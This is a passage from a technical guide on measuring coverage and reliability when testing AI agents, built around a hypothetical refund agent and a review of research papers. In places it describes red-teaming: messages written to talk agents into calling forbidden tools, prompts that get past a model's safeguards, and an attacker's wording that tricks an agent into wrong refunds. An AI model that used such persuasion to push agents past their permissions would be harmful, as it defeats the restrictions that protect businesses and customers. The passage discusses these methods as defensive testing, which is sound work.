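The tests are identical in all three rows. Even a suite that reaches exactly the expected number of states scores only 63 percent, since 1 − e^(−1) is about 0.63. Bhardwaj describes choosing λ as a chicken-and-egg problem, because the tester needs test results to set the constant used to score the tests. A percentage by itself therefore means little, and it is even less useful for comparing different agents. State coverage is more useful for checking whether additional tests of the same agent still reach new states, as long as λ and the sorting of states stay fixed.

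### A combined score can hide a gap

Bhardwaj combines the five results by taking their geometric mean, the fifth root of their product. A very low result reduces this score more than it would reduce an ordinary average, and if any result is zero, the combined score is zero.

A serious gap can still go unnoticed in the combined score. If the marketplace plans to run the refund agent on any of five models but has tested it on only one, model coverage is 20 percent. With the other four measures at 90 percent each, the combined score is 67 percent. A second suite that scores 67 percent on every measure gets the same combined score, although its weaknesses are different.

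The report also proposes using the combined score to decide whether to release an agent. With a minimum of 65 percent, both suites would meet the requirement, and the marketplace could switch to a model it had never tested. A team can avoid this by setting a minimum for each measure, which is also easier to explain to whoever approves the release.

### Does higher coverage find more faults?

Bhardwaj claims that, under "mild regularity conditions" on how faults are distributed, a suite that scores at least as high as another on all five measures should find at least as many different faults on average. The refund agent shows why those conditions matter. A suite that calls order lookup, page retrieval and email has 60 percent tool coverage, while one that calls order lookup and refund has 40 percent. If the only serious fault is a double payment, only the second suite can find it, despite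 its lower score.

The report says that its experiments confirm the claim, but the relevant section doesn't test it. That section describes 5,250 runs on five models and three kinds of task, and reports the tokens, cost and time per run. It doesn't compare test suites with different coverage or count the faults they found. In a later experiment on saving test costs, every model passed every test, so there was no drop in the pass rate to detect. Experiments with deliberately inserted faults were still in preparation.

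The idea remains plausible, because a test can't reveal a fault in a tool the agent doesn't call during that test. A fair experiment would be to insert faults into an agent, draw many test suites of the same size and check whether those with higher coverage find more of the faults. Keeping the size fixed matters because larger suites tend to have both higher coverage and more chances to find a fault.

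### Coverage of a workflow with several agents

Tool coverage counts every unused tool as a gap, even tools that an agent should never use. If the marketplace splits its system into an agent that answers questions about returns and one that makes payments, the team needs evidence that the returns agent cannot be talked into issuing a refund.

Kahani and Bagherzadeh (2026), in *Testing Agentic Workflows with Structural Coverage Criteria*, describe such a system as a graph of agents and tools. They define four coverage criteria:

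- Agent coverage: each agent that the workflow can reach appears in at least one test.
- Allowed-tool coverage: each agent uses each tool it has permission to use.
- Restricted-tool coverage: for each tool an agent must not use, a test produces explicit evidence about that restriction.
- Delegation coverage: each permitted transfer from one agent to another takes place.

The main example is an airline's customer service system. One agent receives messages, one answers common questions with a lookup tool, and one changes seats with a booking tool. The three agents, two allowed links to tools, four forbidden links and four transfers give 13 obligations.

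The researchers applied the method to ten workflows built with OpenAI's Agents SDK, a software kit for building agents. Together the workflows had 49 agents and 47 tools, which produced 403 obligations:

| Obligation | Number |
|---|---|
| Agents | 49 |
| Allowed links between an agent and a tool | 65 |
| Forbidden links between an agent and a tool | 248 |
| Transfers between agents | 41 |
| Total | 403 |

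Tools don't count separately because a test has to show which agent used them. More than 60 percent of the obligations are forbidden links, and their number grows quickly as a system gets larger. The largest workflow has 12 agents and 12 tools. Each tool has one permitted agent, which leaves 132 forbidden links.

A language model then wrote a customer message for each obligation without naming the agent or tool it was meant to trigger. The program ran the message and checked the trace. If the expected step was missing, the model got the trace and tried again, making at most five attempts in total.

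In one workflow, the aim was to make a general assistant transfer the customer to a Spanish-speaking assistant. The general assistant answered the first three messages itself, even though the first was in Spanish. It transferred the customer after the fourth message asked it to reply in Spanish or connect the customer with someone who could. The obligation then counted as covered, although the test doesn't show that the assistant would transfer a customer who simply wrote in Spanish.

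The tests covered 45 of the 65 allowed links (69 percent) and 31 of the 41 transfers (76 percent). The paper's abstract gives 54 of 75 links and 36 of 48 transfers, but those totals don't match the list of obligations. The main results don't include a figure for agent coverage.

A missed obligation can have several causes. Tests reached every allowed tool in the four workflows where tools were at most one transfer from the starting agent. They did worse where a request had to pass through two transfers or where two specialists had similar roles. Of the 20 missed tool links, 11 came from one investment workflow, in which many of the "tools" were transfers that the test program couldn't call. Those misses reflect the test setup more than the agents, so a team should find out why each obligation was missed before writing more tests for it.

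### Testing a forbidden link

If the returns agent never calls the refund tool during testing, it may have respected the restriction, or the tests may not have given it a reason to call the tool. Kahani and Bagherzadeh therefore don't count the absence of a call as coverage. They require explicit evidence in the trace, such as a refusal, a blocked call or an attempted call.

To get that evidence, a language model writes a message meant to get an agent to use the forbidden tool. A stand-in for the tool records any attempt and returns a refusal, so the attempt does no harm. For the marketplace, the message might tell the returns agent that the customer has already confirmed everything and only needs the 40 euros sent.

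The messages led agents to attempt 23 of the 248 forbidden calls, or 9.3 percent. Six of the ten workflows had at least one such attempt. In a financial research workflow, for instance, asking for a single complete answer that included verification could lead the planning agent to do the verifying agent's work.

Attacks succeeded on 23 of the 248 forbidden links. A lower number is better, and the resulting 9.3 percent is not a coverage figure. For the other 225 links, the results don't show how many tests produced a refusal or other explicit evidence and how many never challenged the restriction. Restricted-tool coverage, as the paper defines it, is therefore unknown.

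The count of 23 may also be too low. The airline workflow scored zero out of four, but during a test aimed at the seat-booking agent, the agent that receives messages tried to use the lookup tool, which was also forbidden to it. The program recorded the attempt but didn't count it, because that test had a different target. A team should check every trace against every forbidden link.

However, some of the attempts may have no equivalent in real use. In all ten workflows, the forbidden links are exactly the pairs of agent and tool that aren't on the allowed list. Outside the test, an agent may have no way to call a tool that its developer never gave it. Removing the refund tool from the returns agent is safer than telling the agent not to use it, and the test should then confirm that the harness rejects a call to it.

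The experiment ran each workflow once and took almost 11 hours. GPT-4.1 mini both wrote the messages and ran the agents. The experiment didn't measure whether suites with better coverage find more faults. Kahani and Bagherzadeh suggest measuring this by deleting a restriction or redirecting a transfer, then checking whether the tests detect the change.

A link can also count as covered when the agent's answer is wrong. When the researchers made tools in the airline workflow return malformed data, the agents sometimes turned it into a plausible reply. These runs passed because the check required only that the agent tried the tool, didn't crash, gave a substantial reply and didn't show the customer the raw error.

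### Coverage of written instructions

Much of an agent's intended behaviour is in its written instructions, which a graph of agents and tools leaves out. *Skill Coverage* (Tan, Huang and Sun, 2026) measures how many of those instructions the tests exercise. It studies agent skills, which are reusable documents of instructions for a kind of task, such as editing a spreadsheet.

One method first turns each instruction into a constraint of the form "When (condition), the agent shall (behaviour)." For example, one skill tells the agent to use Excel formulas instead of calculating values elsewhere and pasting them in. The constraint is that when the agent adds calculated values to a spreadsheet, it shall use Excel formulas to calculate them.

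A language model suggests constraints from the whole document, using human-written examples. Human reviewers then remove background information, merge duplicates and split instructions that contain more than one requirement. Each constraint links to its source sentence and must describe something a reader could observe in the trace, so "use formulas" qualifies but an explanation of why formulas are useful does not.

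A constraint counts as covered when its condition occurs in a run, whether or not the agent does what the instruction requires. Suppose the refund agent's instructions tell it to ask which order a customer means if more than one could match:

| What happens in the run | Result |
|---|---|
| The customer has bought only one kettle | Not covered |
| The customer has bought two kettles, and the agent asks which one | Covered, pass |
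| The customer has bought two kettles, and the agent refunds one without asking | Covered, fail |

The failure counts as covered because the test created the situation and exposed the mistake. Code coverage works the same way, since a branch counts as covered even if its code gives the wrong result. If violations counted as uncovered, a team with a low score wouldn't know whether to write more tests or fix the agent. But because violations count as covered, an agent could reach 100 percent skill coverage while violating every instruction, so the team has to report the pass rate next to the coverage.

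Tan and colleagues applied the measure to SkillsBench, a set of agent tasks with matching skills. They extracted 4,283 different constraints from 202 skills and tested five combinations of agent software and model on 87 tasks, three times each:

| Model | Agent software | Constraints covered | Tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | OpenHands | 45.5% | 40.2% |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | OpenHands | 43.7% | 33.0% |
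| GPT-5.5 | Codex | 43.6% | 53.3% |
| GLM 5.1 | OpenHands | 41.6% | 37.6% |
| Opus 4.7 | Claude Code | 38.7% | 52.9% |

Combinations that completed more tasks didn't tend to cover more instructions. Claude Code with Opus 4.7 had the second-highest completion rate and the lowest coverage. Within each combination, successful runs covered more than unsuccessful ones, by an average of 10 percentage points. But when a constraint was covered, agents followed it only slightly more often in successful runs (73.3 percent) than in unsuccessful ones (69.5 percent). Some tasks must have failed for reasons other than ignored instructions, and some successful runs ignored instructions that the task checker didn't test.

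The coverage percentages are averages over individual runs, and they count a constraint again for each task that uses its skill. If only one of two tasks that share a skill exercises a constraint, the average counts that constraint as half covered. Test suite coverage normally counts a constraint as covered if any test exercises it, so the share of constraints that SkillsBench exercises at least once could be higher than 39 to 46 percent.

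A language model, DeepSeek V4 Flash, decided whether each constraint was covered. On a sample of 359 cases, it agreed with human reviewers 88.58 percent of the time about coverage, and 81.89 percent of the time when it also had to separate passes from failures. Two people agreed on coverage in 98.05 percent of the cases. The whole sample came from runs of Codex with GPT-5.5, so DeepSeek's accuracy may differ for the other agents. Because its error rate on coverage is about 11 percent, differences of a few points between agents are weak evidence of a real difference, but the finding that individual runs leave many instructions untested is fairly safe.

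Tan and colleagues also used the violations to improve the skills. When an agent had failed a task and broken an apparently relevant instruction, they rewrote the skill to make that instruction more prominent and ran the task again. On average, 16 percent of the new attempts succeeded. They don't report rerunning the tasks with the original skills for comparison, and since agents' behaviour varies between runs, some of the new attempts would probably have succeeded without the changes.

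The list of constraints is useful even without a percentage, because testers can see from an uncovered constraint which situation to create, such as a customer with two kettles. But like tests derived from code, the list can't show a rule that somebody left out.

Prompt Coverage Adequacy has a similar name, but it is a measure for tests of code that a language model has generated, so it doesn't show which instructions an agent followed while handling a refund.

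### Neuron coverage

Traces show an agent's behaviour from the outside. Researchers have also tried to measure coverage inside the model, beginning with small neural networks such as image classifiers. A neural network is made of units called neurons, each of which produces a number, its activation, for each input. Neuron coverage is the share of neurons whose activation rises above a chosen threshold in at least one test. If the tests push 800 of a network's 1,000 neurons above the threshold, neuron coverage is 80 percent.

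The analogy between neuron coverage and code coverage is weak. A line of code that no test runs can contain a fault that the tests won't reveal. A neuron doesn't have a separate role as a line of code does, and activating it once doesn't show that the network uses it correctly. Measured coverage also depends on the activation threshold, much as state coverage depends on λ.

Harel-Canada and colleagues (2020), in *Is Neuron Coverage a Meaningful Measure for Testing Deep Neural Networks?*, tested whether increasing neuron coverage improves a test suite. They modified existing methods of attacking networks to also activate more neurons. Higher neuron coverage led to fewer detected defects, less natural inputs and outputs that favoured certain classes. Aiming for high neuron coverage may therefore make a test suite worse.

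Neuron coverage has further problems when applied to language models. Some refined versions need the normal range of every neuron's activation, which a tester finds by running all the training data through the network. This is possible for a small classifier but impractical for a model with billions of parameters. Wei, Zhang and colleagues (2026) say in *RACC* that only five of the neuron-level criteria can be adapted to language models, and argue that most neuron activity has nothing to do with safety. A hundred harmless questions about gardening, cooking and chess could raise neuron coverage without testing whether the model refuses a dangerous request.

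### Coverage of safety concepts inside a model

RACC, published in February 2026, looks for parts of the model's internal activity that relate to safety. It measures how thoroughly a set of prompts tests whether a model can be led to produce harmful content. It works in three stages:

1. The tester collects a small set of harmful prompts that represent the risks of interest. The program runs the model on them and records the hidden state, a long list of numbers inside the model, for each prompt. It then finds the main directions in which these hidden states vary, using a standard method called principal component analysis.
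2. For each test prompt, the program calculates how far the model's hidden state lies along each of these directions.
3. It turns the results into coverage scores using six criteria. Some count individual directions, which stand for safety concepts, and others count combinations of them.

For a prompt x, the calculation in the second stage is:

fⱼ(x) = vⱼ · (h(x) − μ)

Here h(x) is the hidden state, μ is the average hidden state for the harmful prompts collected at the start, and vⱼ is the direction for concept j. If a hidden state had only two numbers and differed from the average by (2, 1), its score along the direction (0.6, 0.8) would be 2 × 0.6 + 1 × 0.8 = 2.

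Wei and colleagues set three requirements for a coverage measure. Rewording a prompt or adding harmless prompts should not raise coverage, but adding prompts that can get past the model's safeguards should. They report that RACC met these requirements on several language models and sets of safety tests, while measures based on individual neurons did not. They also report that RACC helped to prioritise tests and select attack prompts.

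The requirement about rewording addresses the same problem as PIPETTE, the attack tool that counts techniques instead of wordings. RACC addresses this problem using the model's hidden states, so it doesn't need a written description of each prompt.

The initial set of harmful prompts limits what RACC can measure. If the set contains nothing about stealing private data, RACC may have no direction that represents it, and tests of that risk could add little to the score. Even a direction that accounts for much of the variation between prompts may not match a concept people would recognise, such as fraud or violence.

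RACC would need changes to suit the refund agent. It measures how a model represents harmful prompts, but an instruction to refund 40 euros is not harmful in itself. A tester could start from examples of prompt injection, but would have to check that the resulting directions separate a planted instruction from a genuine request with the same wording. The score comes from the model's hidden state when it reads a prompt, so the tester would still need the trace to find out whether the agent issued the refund.

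### Who can use each measure

Most companies that build agents rent a model from a provider. They receive the model's text and tool calls but not its hidden states, which rules out neuron coverage and RACC:

| Measure | What the tester needs | Possible with a rented model? |
|---|---|---|
| The five measures from Bhardwaj | Traces, and a list of tools, their limits and the supported models | Yes |
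| Workflow coverage from Kahani and Bagherzadeh | A description of agents, tools and permissions, and a harness that records forbidden calls | Yes |
| Skill coverage from Tan and colleagues | Written instructions, detailed traces, reviewers and a judge | Yes |
| Neuron coverage | The activations of the model's neurons | No |
| RACC from Wei and colleagues | The model's hidden states and a set of harmful prompts | No |

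The model's provider can use the internal measures, and so can a team that runs an open-weight model on its own computers. A marketplace could compute them on an open-weight model and use the results to choose prompts for the model it rents, but the two models may represent the same prompt differently, so the coverage figure wouldn't apply to the rented model.

For a refund agent on a rented model, written instructions are the best place to start measuring coverage. A constraint such as "ask which order the customer means" states what the agent should do, so a trace can show both that the situation arose and that the agent handled it correctly. Tool coverage is an additional check that takes a few lines of code. If the email tool appears in none of the traces, the team knows it hasn't tested whether the agent can leak a customer's address.

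## How many runs are needed, and what can be said about inputs never tried?

An instruction counts as covered after one run in which its situation comes up. If the agent once asked a customer with two kettles which one was cracked, the team knows that it can ask, but not how often it does. An agent that guesses one time in five passes a single run 80 percent of the time and three runs in a row about half the time.

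The coverage target for the refund agent required the right response in at least nine of ten live runs, but ten runs are a weak test. An agent that responds correctly 70 percent of the time would meet the target in about 15 percent of ten-run tests, and one that responds correctly 90 percent of the time would miss it in about 26 percent.

### What a clean record proves

Suppose each run fails with probability p and the runs are independent, so one result has no effect on the next. The chance that n runs all succeed is (1 − p)ⁿ. A high failure rate makes a clean record unlikely, so the tester looks for the rate at which the chance of one drops to 5 percent:

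(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

After n runs without a failure, the tester can say with 95 percent confidence that the failure rate is below p, where (1 − p)^n = 0.05. If the true rate were higher than p, the chance of n clean runs would be less than 5 percent. With more than about 30 runs, p is close to 3/n, because ln(0.05) is about −3 and ln(1 − p) is about −p when p is small.

| Clean runs | Failure rate is below | Time at ten seconds per run |
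|---|---|---|
| 1 | 95% | 10 seconds |
| 12 | 22% | 2 minutes |
| 100 | 3% | 17 minutes |
| 300 | 1% | 50 minutes |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 8 hours |

A fault that affects one request in 10,000 has a 97 percent chance of not appearing in 300 runs, but a marketplace that handles 100,000 requests should expect to see it about ten times. *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models* (2026) warns that, because of this difference in scale, behaviour nobody observed during development is likely to become prominent in deployment.

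Small tests also can't separate good systems from slightly better ones. *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability* (2026) compared models on variations of school maths questions, using an evaluation size of one million. On one set of variations, gpt-oss-20b failed 0.0254 percent of the time and Qwen2.5-Math-7B failed 0.0614 percent of the time. Either model would probably complete 300 runs without a mistake.

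### 300 runs of 25 tests

If the team runs each of the 25 pairwise tests 12 times and sees no failures, the average failure rate across the tests is below about 1 percent. This holds even if some tests are more likely to fail than others, because uneven failure rates make a result of no failures less likely than equal rates with the same average.

Each test has only 12 runs, however, so its failure rate could be as high as 22 percent. The two figures are compatible because an agent that failed one test 22 percent of the time and never failed the other 24 would have an average failure rate of 0.9 percent.

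The average also gives every test the same weight, even though customers send some kinds of request more often than others. Only one of the 25 tests contains an ordinary request that the agent should pay straight away. If 60 percent of customers send requests like that one, and it is the test with the 22 percent failure rate, 13 percent of all customers get the wrong response. The team can reduce the risk of missing such a problem by running the ordinary request far more than 12 times.

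Extra runs can also go to tests where a hidden failure seems likely. *Prioritizing Repeated LLM Evaluation for Hidden Failure Discovery* (2026) ranks prompts for further runs by their first results and the structure they share with other prompts. For example, if the agent fails one test with a missing order number, the team could repeat other tests that leave out a detail. This is a sensible way to find failures, but the team should exclude those runs from its estimate of the average rate because it chose them for looking risky.

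### Pass, fail or inconclusive

Most tests of a live model produce some failures, so the team needs a range for the true success rate. In AgentAssay, Bhardwaj calculates a 95 percent confidence interval and compares it with a required rate. The agent passes if the whole interval is at or above the required rate and fails if the whole interval is below it. Otherwise, the result is inconclusive. With a required rate of 85 percent:

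| Right responses | 95% interval for the true rate | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| 35 of 50 | 56% to 81% | Fail |
| 45 of 50 | 79% to 96% | Inconclusive |
| 90 of 100 | 83% to 94% | Inconclusive |
| 180 of 200 | 85.1% to 93.4% | Pass |

The agent is right 90 percent of the time in each of the last three rows, and only the amount of evidence differs. A team has to decide in advance what an inconclusive result means for a release. For an agent that moves money, it should mean more runs, or no release if the team can't do them.

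Running many tests also makes a false alarm more likely. Suppose the team compares a new version of the agent with the old one on all 25 tests and accepts a 5 percent chance of a false alarm on each. If nothing has changed and the tests are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm is 72 percent. Bhardwaj uses the Holm-Bonferroni correction to limit that chance to 5 percent. The correction sorts the tests from smallest to largest p-value, the probability of a drop at least as large as the observed one if the agent has not got worse. The smallest p-value must be at most 0.05/25, or 0.002, the next at most 0.05/24, and so on. The correction stops at the first p-value above its limit.

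A claim that depends on all 25 tests being clean doesn't need this correction, because any test with a failure rate above 22 percent would have at least a 95 percent chance of failing in its 12 runs. The correction is needed if some tests fail and the team makes a separate claim about each clean one. Dividing the 5 percent by 25 raises the upper limit on the failure rate for a test with 12 clean runs from 22 to about 40 percent.

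### Stopping when the evidence is strong enough

Fixing the number of runs at 100 wastes money if the answer is clear after 20. A sequential test recalculates the evidence after every run and stops once it is strong enough. Bhardwaj uses Wald's sequential probability ratio test, which compares two claims, for example that the agent is right 90 percent of the time or only 80 percent. The calculation starts with a ratio of 1:

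- Each right response multiplies the ratio by 0.8/0.9, or about 0.89.
- Each wrong response multiplies it by 0.2/0.1, or 2.
- The agent passes when the ratio falls to 0.105 and fails when it reaches 18.

These limits keep the chance of failing the better agent at about 5 percent and the chance of passing the worse one at about 10 percent. An agent that makes no mistakes passes after 20 runs, and one that starts with five mistakes in a row fails after five. Each isolated mistake costs about six more right responses. On average, the test takes about 54 runs if the true rate is exactly 90 or exactly 80 percent, compared with about 100 for a test of fixed size. (Bhardwaj gives 34 runs for the 80 percent case, but his formula gives about 54.)

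A team can't get the same saving by recalculating an ordinary confidence interval after every run and stopping at the first good one, because each recalculation is another chance to be misled. Repeating a whole test until it shows no failures has the same flaw. An agent that fails 1 percent of the time has about a 5 percent chance of completing 300 runs without a failure. If the team repeats the 300-run test up to ten times, the chance of getting a failure-free result rises to about 40 percent.

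### What AgentAssay's experiment measured

Bhardwaj ran 7,605 trials on five models and three kinds of task (online shopping, customer support and writing code) for a total of $227. He compared testing methods on four of the models, with 25 repetitions for each of ten combinations of model and task. The sequential test stopped after 22 runs, 78 percent fewer than the fixed 100.

This saving comes from an easy case. The agents passed every run, so the ratio changed in the same way each time and the test always stopped after exactly 22 runs. An agent that sometimes fails would need more runs. Because there was no drop in the success rate to detect, the sequential test and the fixed 100 runs both had a measured power (the chance of detecting a change) of zero. The trials were also short, with four of the five models averaging fewer than 150 tokens per trial.

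Another method in the report had a power of 86 percent. It turns each trace into a behavioural fingerprint, a short list of numbers describing features such as tool use and output length, and tests whether those numbers have changed. Such a change may be harmless. For example, a new version of the refund agent might write longer replies and still pay the right amount.

The report also claims a 100 percent saving from analysing stored traces without new runs. Stored traces can work for measuring coverage, but they can't show how a new version behaves, and Bhardwaj acknowledges that detecting a regression requires new runs.

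### Estimating how often the agent will do something new

A clean record limits how often the agent fails. The traces can also show whether it is still doing things the team hasn't seen. Suppose the 300 runs contain 40 different paths, or sequences of steps, and 12 of those paths appear in only one run each. The Good-Turing estimate of the chance that the next run will follow a new path is:

12 ÷ 300 = 4 percent

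To see why, we can set aside each run in turn and check whether its path appears in the other 299. For 12 runs it doesn't, so 4 percent of the runs would have been new to someone who had seen all the others. *STADS* (Böhme, 2018), which applies this approach to software testing, reports that Alan Turing developed it while breaking Enigma codes in the Second World War.

The estimate is rough after only 300 runs. Böhme cites a proof that its mean squared error is below 1/n, which implies a typical error of less than 6 percentage points. The guarantee for any one set of runs is much weaker. A formula in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) gives a margin of about 30 points at 95 percent confidence after 300 runs, and reducing it to 5 points takes more than 10,000 runs. The team can therefore treat 4 percent as a sign that testing still finds new paths, but not as an upper limit on how many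 customers will trigger one.

### Estimating how many paths are missing

Chao1, an estimator from ecology, uses the paths that appear once and twice to estimate the total. If 6 of the 40 paths appear exactly twice:

40 + 12² ÷ (2 × 6) = 52

The tests have therefore covered about 77 percent of the estimated paths. The formula is right on average if the rare paths are all equally likely. In this example, each rare path would appear an average of once in 300 runs. About as many rare paths would then appear zero times as once, which accounts for the 12 missing paths.

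In practice, some rare paths are much rarer than others, and thousands of them could exist without appearing in 300 runs. *Blind-Spot Mass* (Pal, Bhattacharya and Singh, 2026) notes that Chao1 is a lower-bound estimator for this reason, so the team should report "at least about 52 paths". Dividing the number of observed paths by this estimate, which is probably too low, makes coverage look better than it is.

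If the next run follows a new path, the team will have seen 41 paths, 13 of them only once. The estimated total then rises to 55, and coverage drops from 77 to 74 percent.

Both estimates depend on what counts as a different path. In data from wearable motion sensors, Pal and colleagues found 14 kinds of situation when they described each recording only by activity, such as walking, and 78 when they added the sensor's tilt and the intensity of the movement. The finer description put more of the data in situations with too few examples. For the refund agent, recording only the tool names in each path will give a lower estimate of what is missing than also recording whether the customer owned one kettle or two.

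Pal and colleagues also count a situation as a blind spot if it appears fewer than a chosen number of times, such as five. This is useful for an agent whose behaviour varies, because a path that appeared once has hardly been tested.

### Residual risk

In fuzzing, residual risk is the chance that the next input will reveal a bug when testing has found none so far. Böhme treats each kind of program behaviour as a species and each test as a field observation. If a bug counts as a species of its own, the chance of finding a bug can't exceed the chance of finding any new species. *Assurances in Software Testing* (2018) therefore uses the Good-Turing estimate of the chance of finding a new species as an upper bound on residual risk.

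For the refund agent, 300 clean runs limit the failure rate to about 1 percent, which is tighter than the 4 percent Good-Turing estimate for new paths. The Good-Turing estimate is more useful for deciding whether further tests are likely to show anything new, but it can't rule out mistakes on familiar paths, such as a refund on the wrong kettle.

The calculation needs care when one run can show several new things. In *Dependency-aware Residual Risk Analysis*, Lee and Böhme (2025) give the example of a program with a rarely visited section of about 1,000 pieces of code. After 100 runs, one of which entered that section, 1,021 pieces of code had appeared only once. Dividing 1,021 by 100 gives 10.21, which is too large to be a probability. Lee and Böhme instead count the runs that reached code that no other run reached. There were three, so the estimate is 3 percent.

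On eight real programs, this method's median error was one-fifth that of the usual calculation. A team that measures coverage of written instructions should count runs in the same way, because a single unusual conversation can trigger several instructions for the first time.

### The chance of a new kind of failure

*Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (Li, Hays and colleagues, 2026) estimates the chance that the next run will show a kind of failure the team hasn't seen before. The paper's limit on that chance is valid no matter when the team stops testing, so the team can check it after every run.

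The method works like a series of bets against the claim that at least, say, 10 percent of runs still show a new kind of failure. In a simplified version, the gambler starts with 1 euro. Each run without a new kind of failure multiplies the money by 1.05, and each run with one multiplies it by 0.55. If the claim is true, the bets don't make money on average, and the gambler has at most a 5 percent chance of ever reaching 20 euros. Reaching 20 euros is therefore good evidence that fewer than 10 percent of runs still show a new kind of failure. This takes 62 runs if no new kind of failure appears.

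Early in testing, nearly every failure is new, so the gambler would lose almost everything. Li and colleagues therefore split the money among many gamblers who start at different times and bet different shares of their money.

The researchers tried the method on about 5,000 real sessions with coding agents. A language model had identified failures in these sessions, and the researchers had grouped them into 538 kinds. When they simulated testing by drawing sessions at random, they needed an average of 3,045 sessions to show that the chance of a new kind of failure was below 10 percent. A team with a few hundred runs is unlikely to get a strong guarantee for an agent that can fail in hundreds of ways.

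Checking thousands of traces by hand is expensive. Using a cheap automatic judge and randomly checking its verdicts reduced the number of sessions that needed a reliable label to 896, but raised the total number of sessions to 8,943. This would suit a team that can run its agent cheaply but has few reviewers.

The limit treats all failures as equally serious, so a new kind of spelling mistake counts the same as a new way of sending money to a stranger. Li and colleagues acknowledge that no amount of sampling can put an upper limit on the expected harm if an extremely unlikely failure could do unlimited damage.

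### Forecasting rare behaviour

A message that has never caused a failure may still cause one if the team sends it often enough. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) measures the probability that each message in a test set produces a harmful response. It then uses the ten highest probabilities to forecast the highest probability in a much larger set.

Their formula is easiest to follow with the probability written as a power of ten. Each time the number of messages grows tenfold, the exponent shrinks by the same factor. Suppose the most dangerous of 100 messages to the refund agent causes a wrong payment 0.1 percent of the time, and the most dangerous of 1,000 does so 1 percent of the time:

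| Number of messages | Exponent | Risk from the most dangerous message |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | −3 | 0.1% |
| 1,000 | −2 | 1% |
| 10,000 | −1.33 | 4.6% |
| 100,000 | −0.89 | 13% |

The first two rows are measurements and the last two are forecasts. In tests using requests for instructions on making dangerous substances, the researchers used 900 messages to forecast the risk from 90,000. The forecast was within a factor of ten of the true risk 86 percent of the time. Across all the sizes they tried, forecasts of the highest risk were too low 34 percent of the time, compared with 72 percent for a simpler method. The models were versions of Claude from 2024, so the figures may differ for current models.

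Most of these forecasts used the exact probability of a particular response, which the researchers could calculate. A marketplace that rents its model would usually have to estimate each probability from repeated runs. Running 1,000 messages 100 times each would take more than 11 days at ten seconds per run, although the team could stop early on messages that look safe.

Newer methods try to estimate small probabilities with fewer runs. Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026), in *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*, stop the model partway through its responses and use more of the remaining runs to continue the partial responses that seem most likely to end in the rare event. Judging this requires access to the model's internal activity, so the method doesn't suit a rented model. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) deals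 with probabilities between one in 100,000 and one in a billion, which are too small to measure by ordinary sampling.

### When the runs are not a random sample

All these calculations assume that the tests resemble future use and that each run is an independent draw. Repeated runs can easily break the second assumption. Bhardwaj notes that some providers cache replies to identical inputs. If the refund agent gets the same cached reply in all 12 runs of each test, the 300 runs contain only 25 independent results, and the limit on the average failure rate rises from 1 to 11 percent. Caching also distorts the Good-Turing estimate, because a path that should have appeared once appears 12 times and no longer looks rare. Memory can have a similar effect if the agent stores notes from one run and reads them in the next. The team should reset the memory and the order records before each run and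 turn off caching where it can.

When a generator learns from earlier results, its chance of finding a particular error rises during the campaign, so an estimate based on all the runs so far can be too low for the next one. Böhme, Liyanage and Wüstholz (2021) call this adaptive bias and develop estimators for it in *Estimating Residual Risk in Greybox Fuzzing*. A simpler option for the refund agent is to use the adaptive generator to find faults and a separate random sample of requests to estimate rates.

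Customers' requests change too, for example when people return unwanted presents in January. Li and colleagues weight the test results to correct for a known difference between the tests and real use. If mixed-language messages make up 5 percent of the tests but 15 percent of real requests, a new kind of failure in a mixed-language test counts three times. The team needs to know both percentages, and weighting can't correct for a kind of request that the tests never include.

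An update to the model can make earlier results irrelevant. If the provider changes the model after 200 of the 300 clean runs, only the last 100 come from the agent that customers will use, and the upper limit on its failure rate rises from 1 percent to 3 percent. Bhardwaj recommends finishing a test within the usual time between updates. The team should also record the model version in every trace so it knows which runs it can combine.

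Attackers choose their messages deliberately. Suppose one wording in 1,000 persuades the agent to refund an undamaged kettle every time. A sample of 300 random messages would miss it 74 percent of the time, and a failure rate of 0.1 percent would look acceptable. But a dishonest customer who finds that wording can use it for every order and share it with others. Jones and colleagues didn't study attackers who adapt to the model, and their forecasts apply only to more messages of the same kind. To estimate the risk from attackers, the team needs an adaptive search instead of a random sample.

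## How can a coverage claim be verified?

Suppose the refund agent's team reports that its tests cover all 217 pairs in the coverage target and that the agent made no wrong payments. Before anyone relies on this, a reviewer from outside the team should ask:

- Are the 217 pairs the right things to test?
- Did the tests really exercise them?
- Would the tests have failed if the agent had been faulty?

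Each question needs separate evidence because a test suite could exercise every pair on a list that omits the age of the order, or exercise a good list without checking what the agent paid.

### Is the denominator right?

A reviewer can trace each factor back to its source, but that only finds factors the team doesn't need. To find missing ones, the reviewer has to start from the refund policy, past incidents and real requests, and look for the factor that represents each one.

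The refund agent's six factors (text source, language, completeness, amount, order state and tool reply) fail this check because they omit four things the policy also depends on: the order's age, whether the item is faulty, whether it was sold as final sale and whether the order belongs to the customer. The suite could therefore reach 100 percent coverage even if every test used a 12-day-old order for a cracked kettle. The decision-table tests vary age and condition, but they call the rule directly, without the model.

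Suppose the team adds the factors age, sale type and ownership, with two values each, and condition, with three (faulty, working, not stated). With the same two exclusions as before, the number of pairs to cover grows from 217 to 454. If each new factor has the same value in every existing test, the suite covers 315 of those pairs, and coverage drops from 100 to 69 percent although no test has changed.

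Incidents and traffic can reveal other gaps. If the marketplace once refunded the wrong kettle when a customer had ordered two, the number of orders that match the customer's description should be a factor. The reviewer can also try to assign each of 200 recent requests a value for every factor. A message in Polish that fits none of the language values shows that a language is missing.

Experienced testers can disagree widely about the factors. *An Extensive Empirical Study on Evaluation Metrics for Combinatorial Interaction Testing* lists three input models that different researchers built for grep, a program that searches text. The models have seven, nine and 15 parameters. By my count, their denominators would be 349, 628 and 2,275 value pairs before exclusions.

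A test suite that covers every pair of factor values in the smallest input model may cover only a fraction of the pairs in the largest. The reviewer should therefore list factors before reading the team's list, and the team should record why it rejects any of the reviewer's suggestions.

More tests can't make up for a parameter missing from the model. The same study built reduced models from the first 40, 60 or 80 percent of each program's parameters and left the others at their default values. Some faults appear only when an omitted parameter has a non-default value, so no test from the reduced model can find them, even if the tests fully cover that model.

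### Testing a benchmark with new cases

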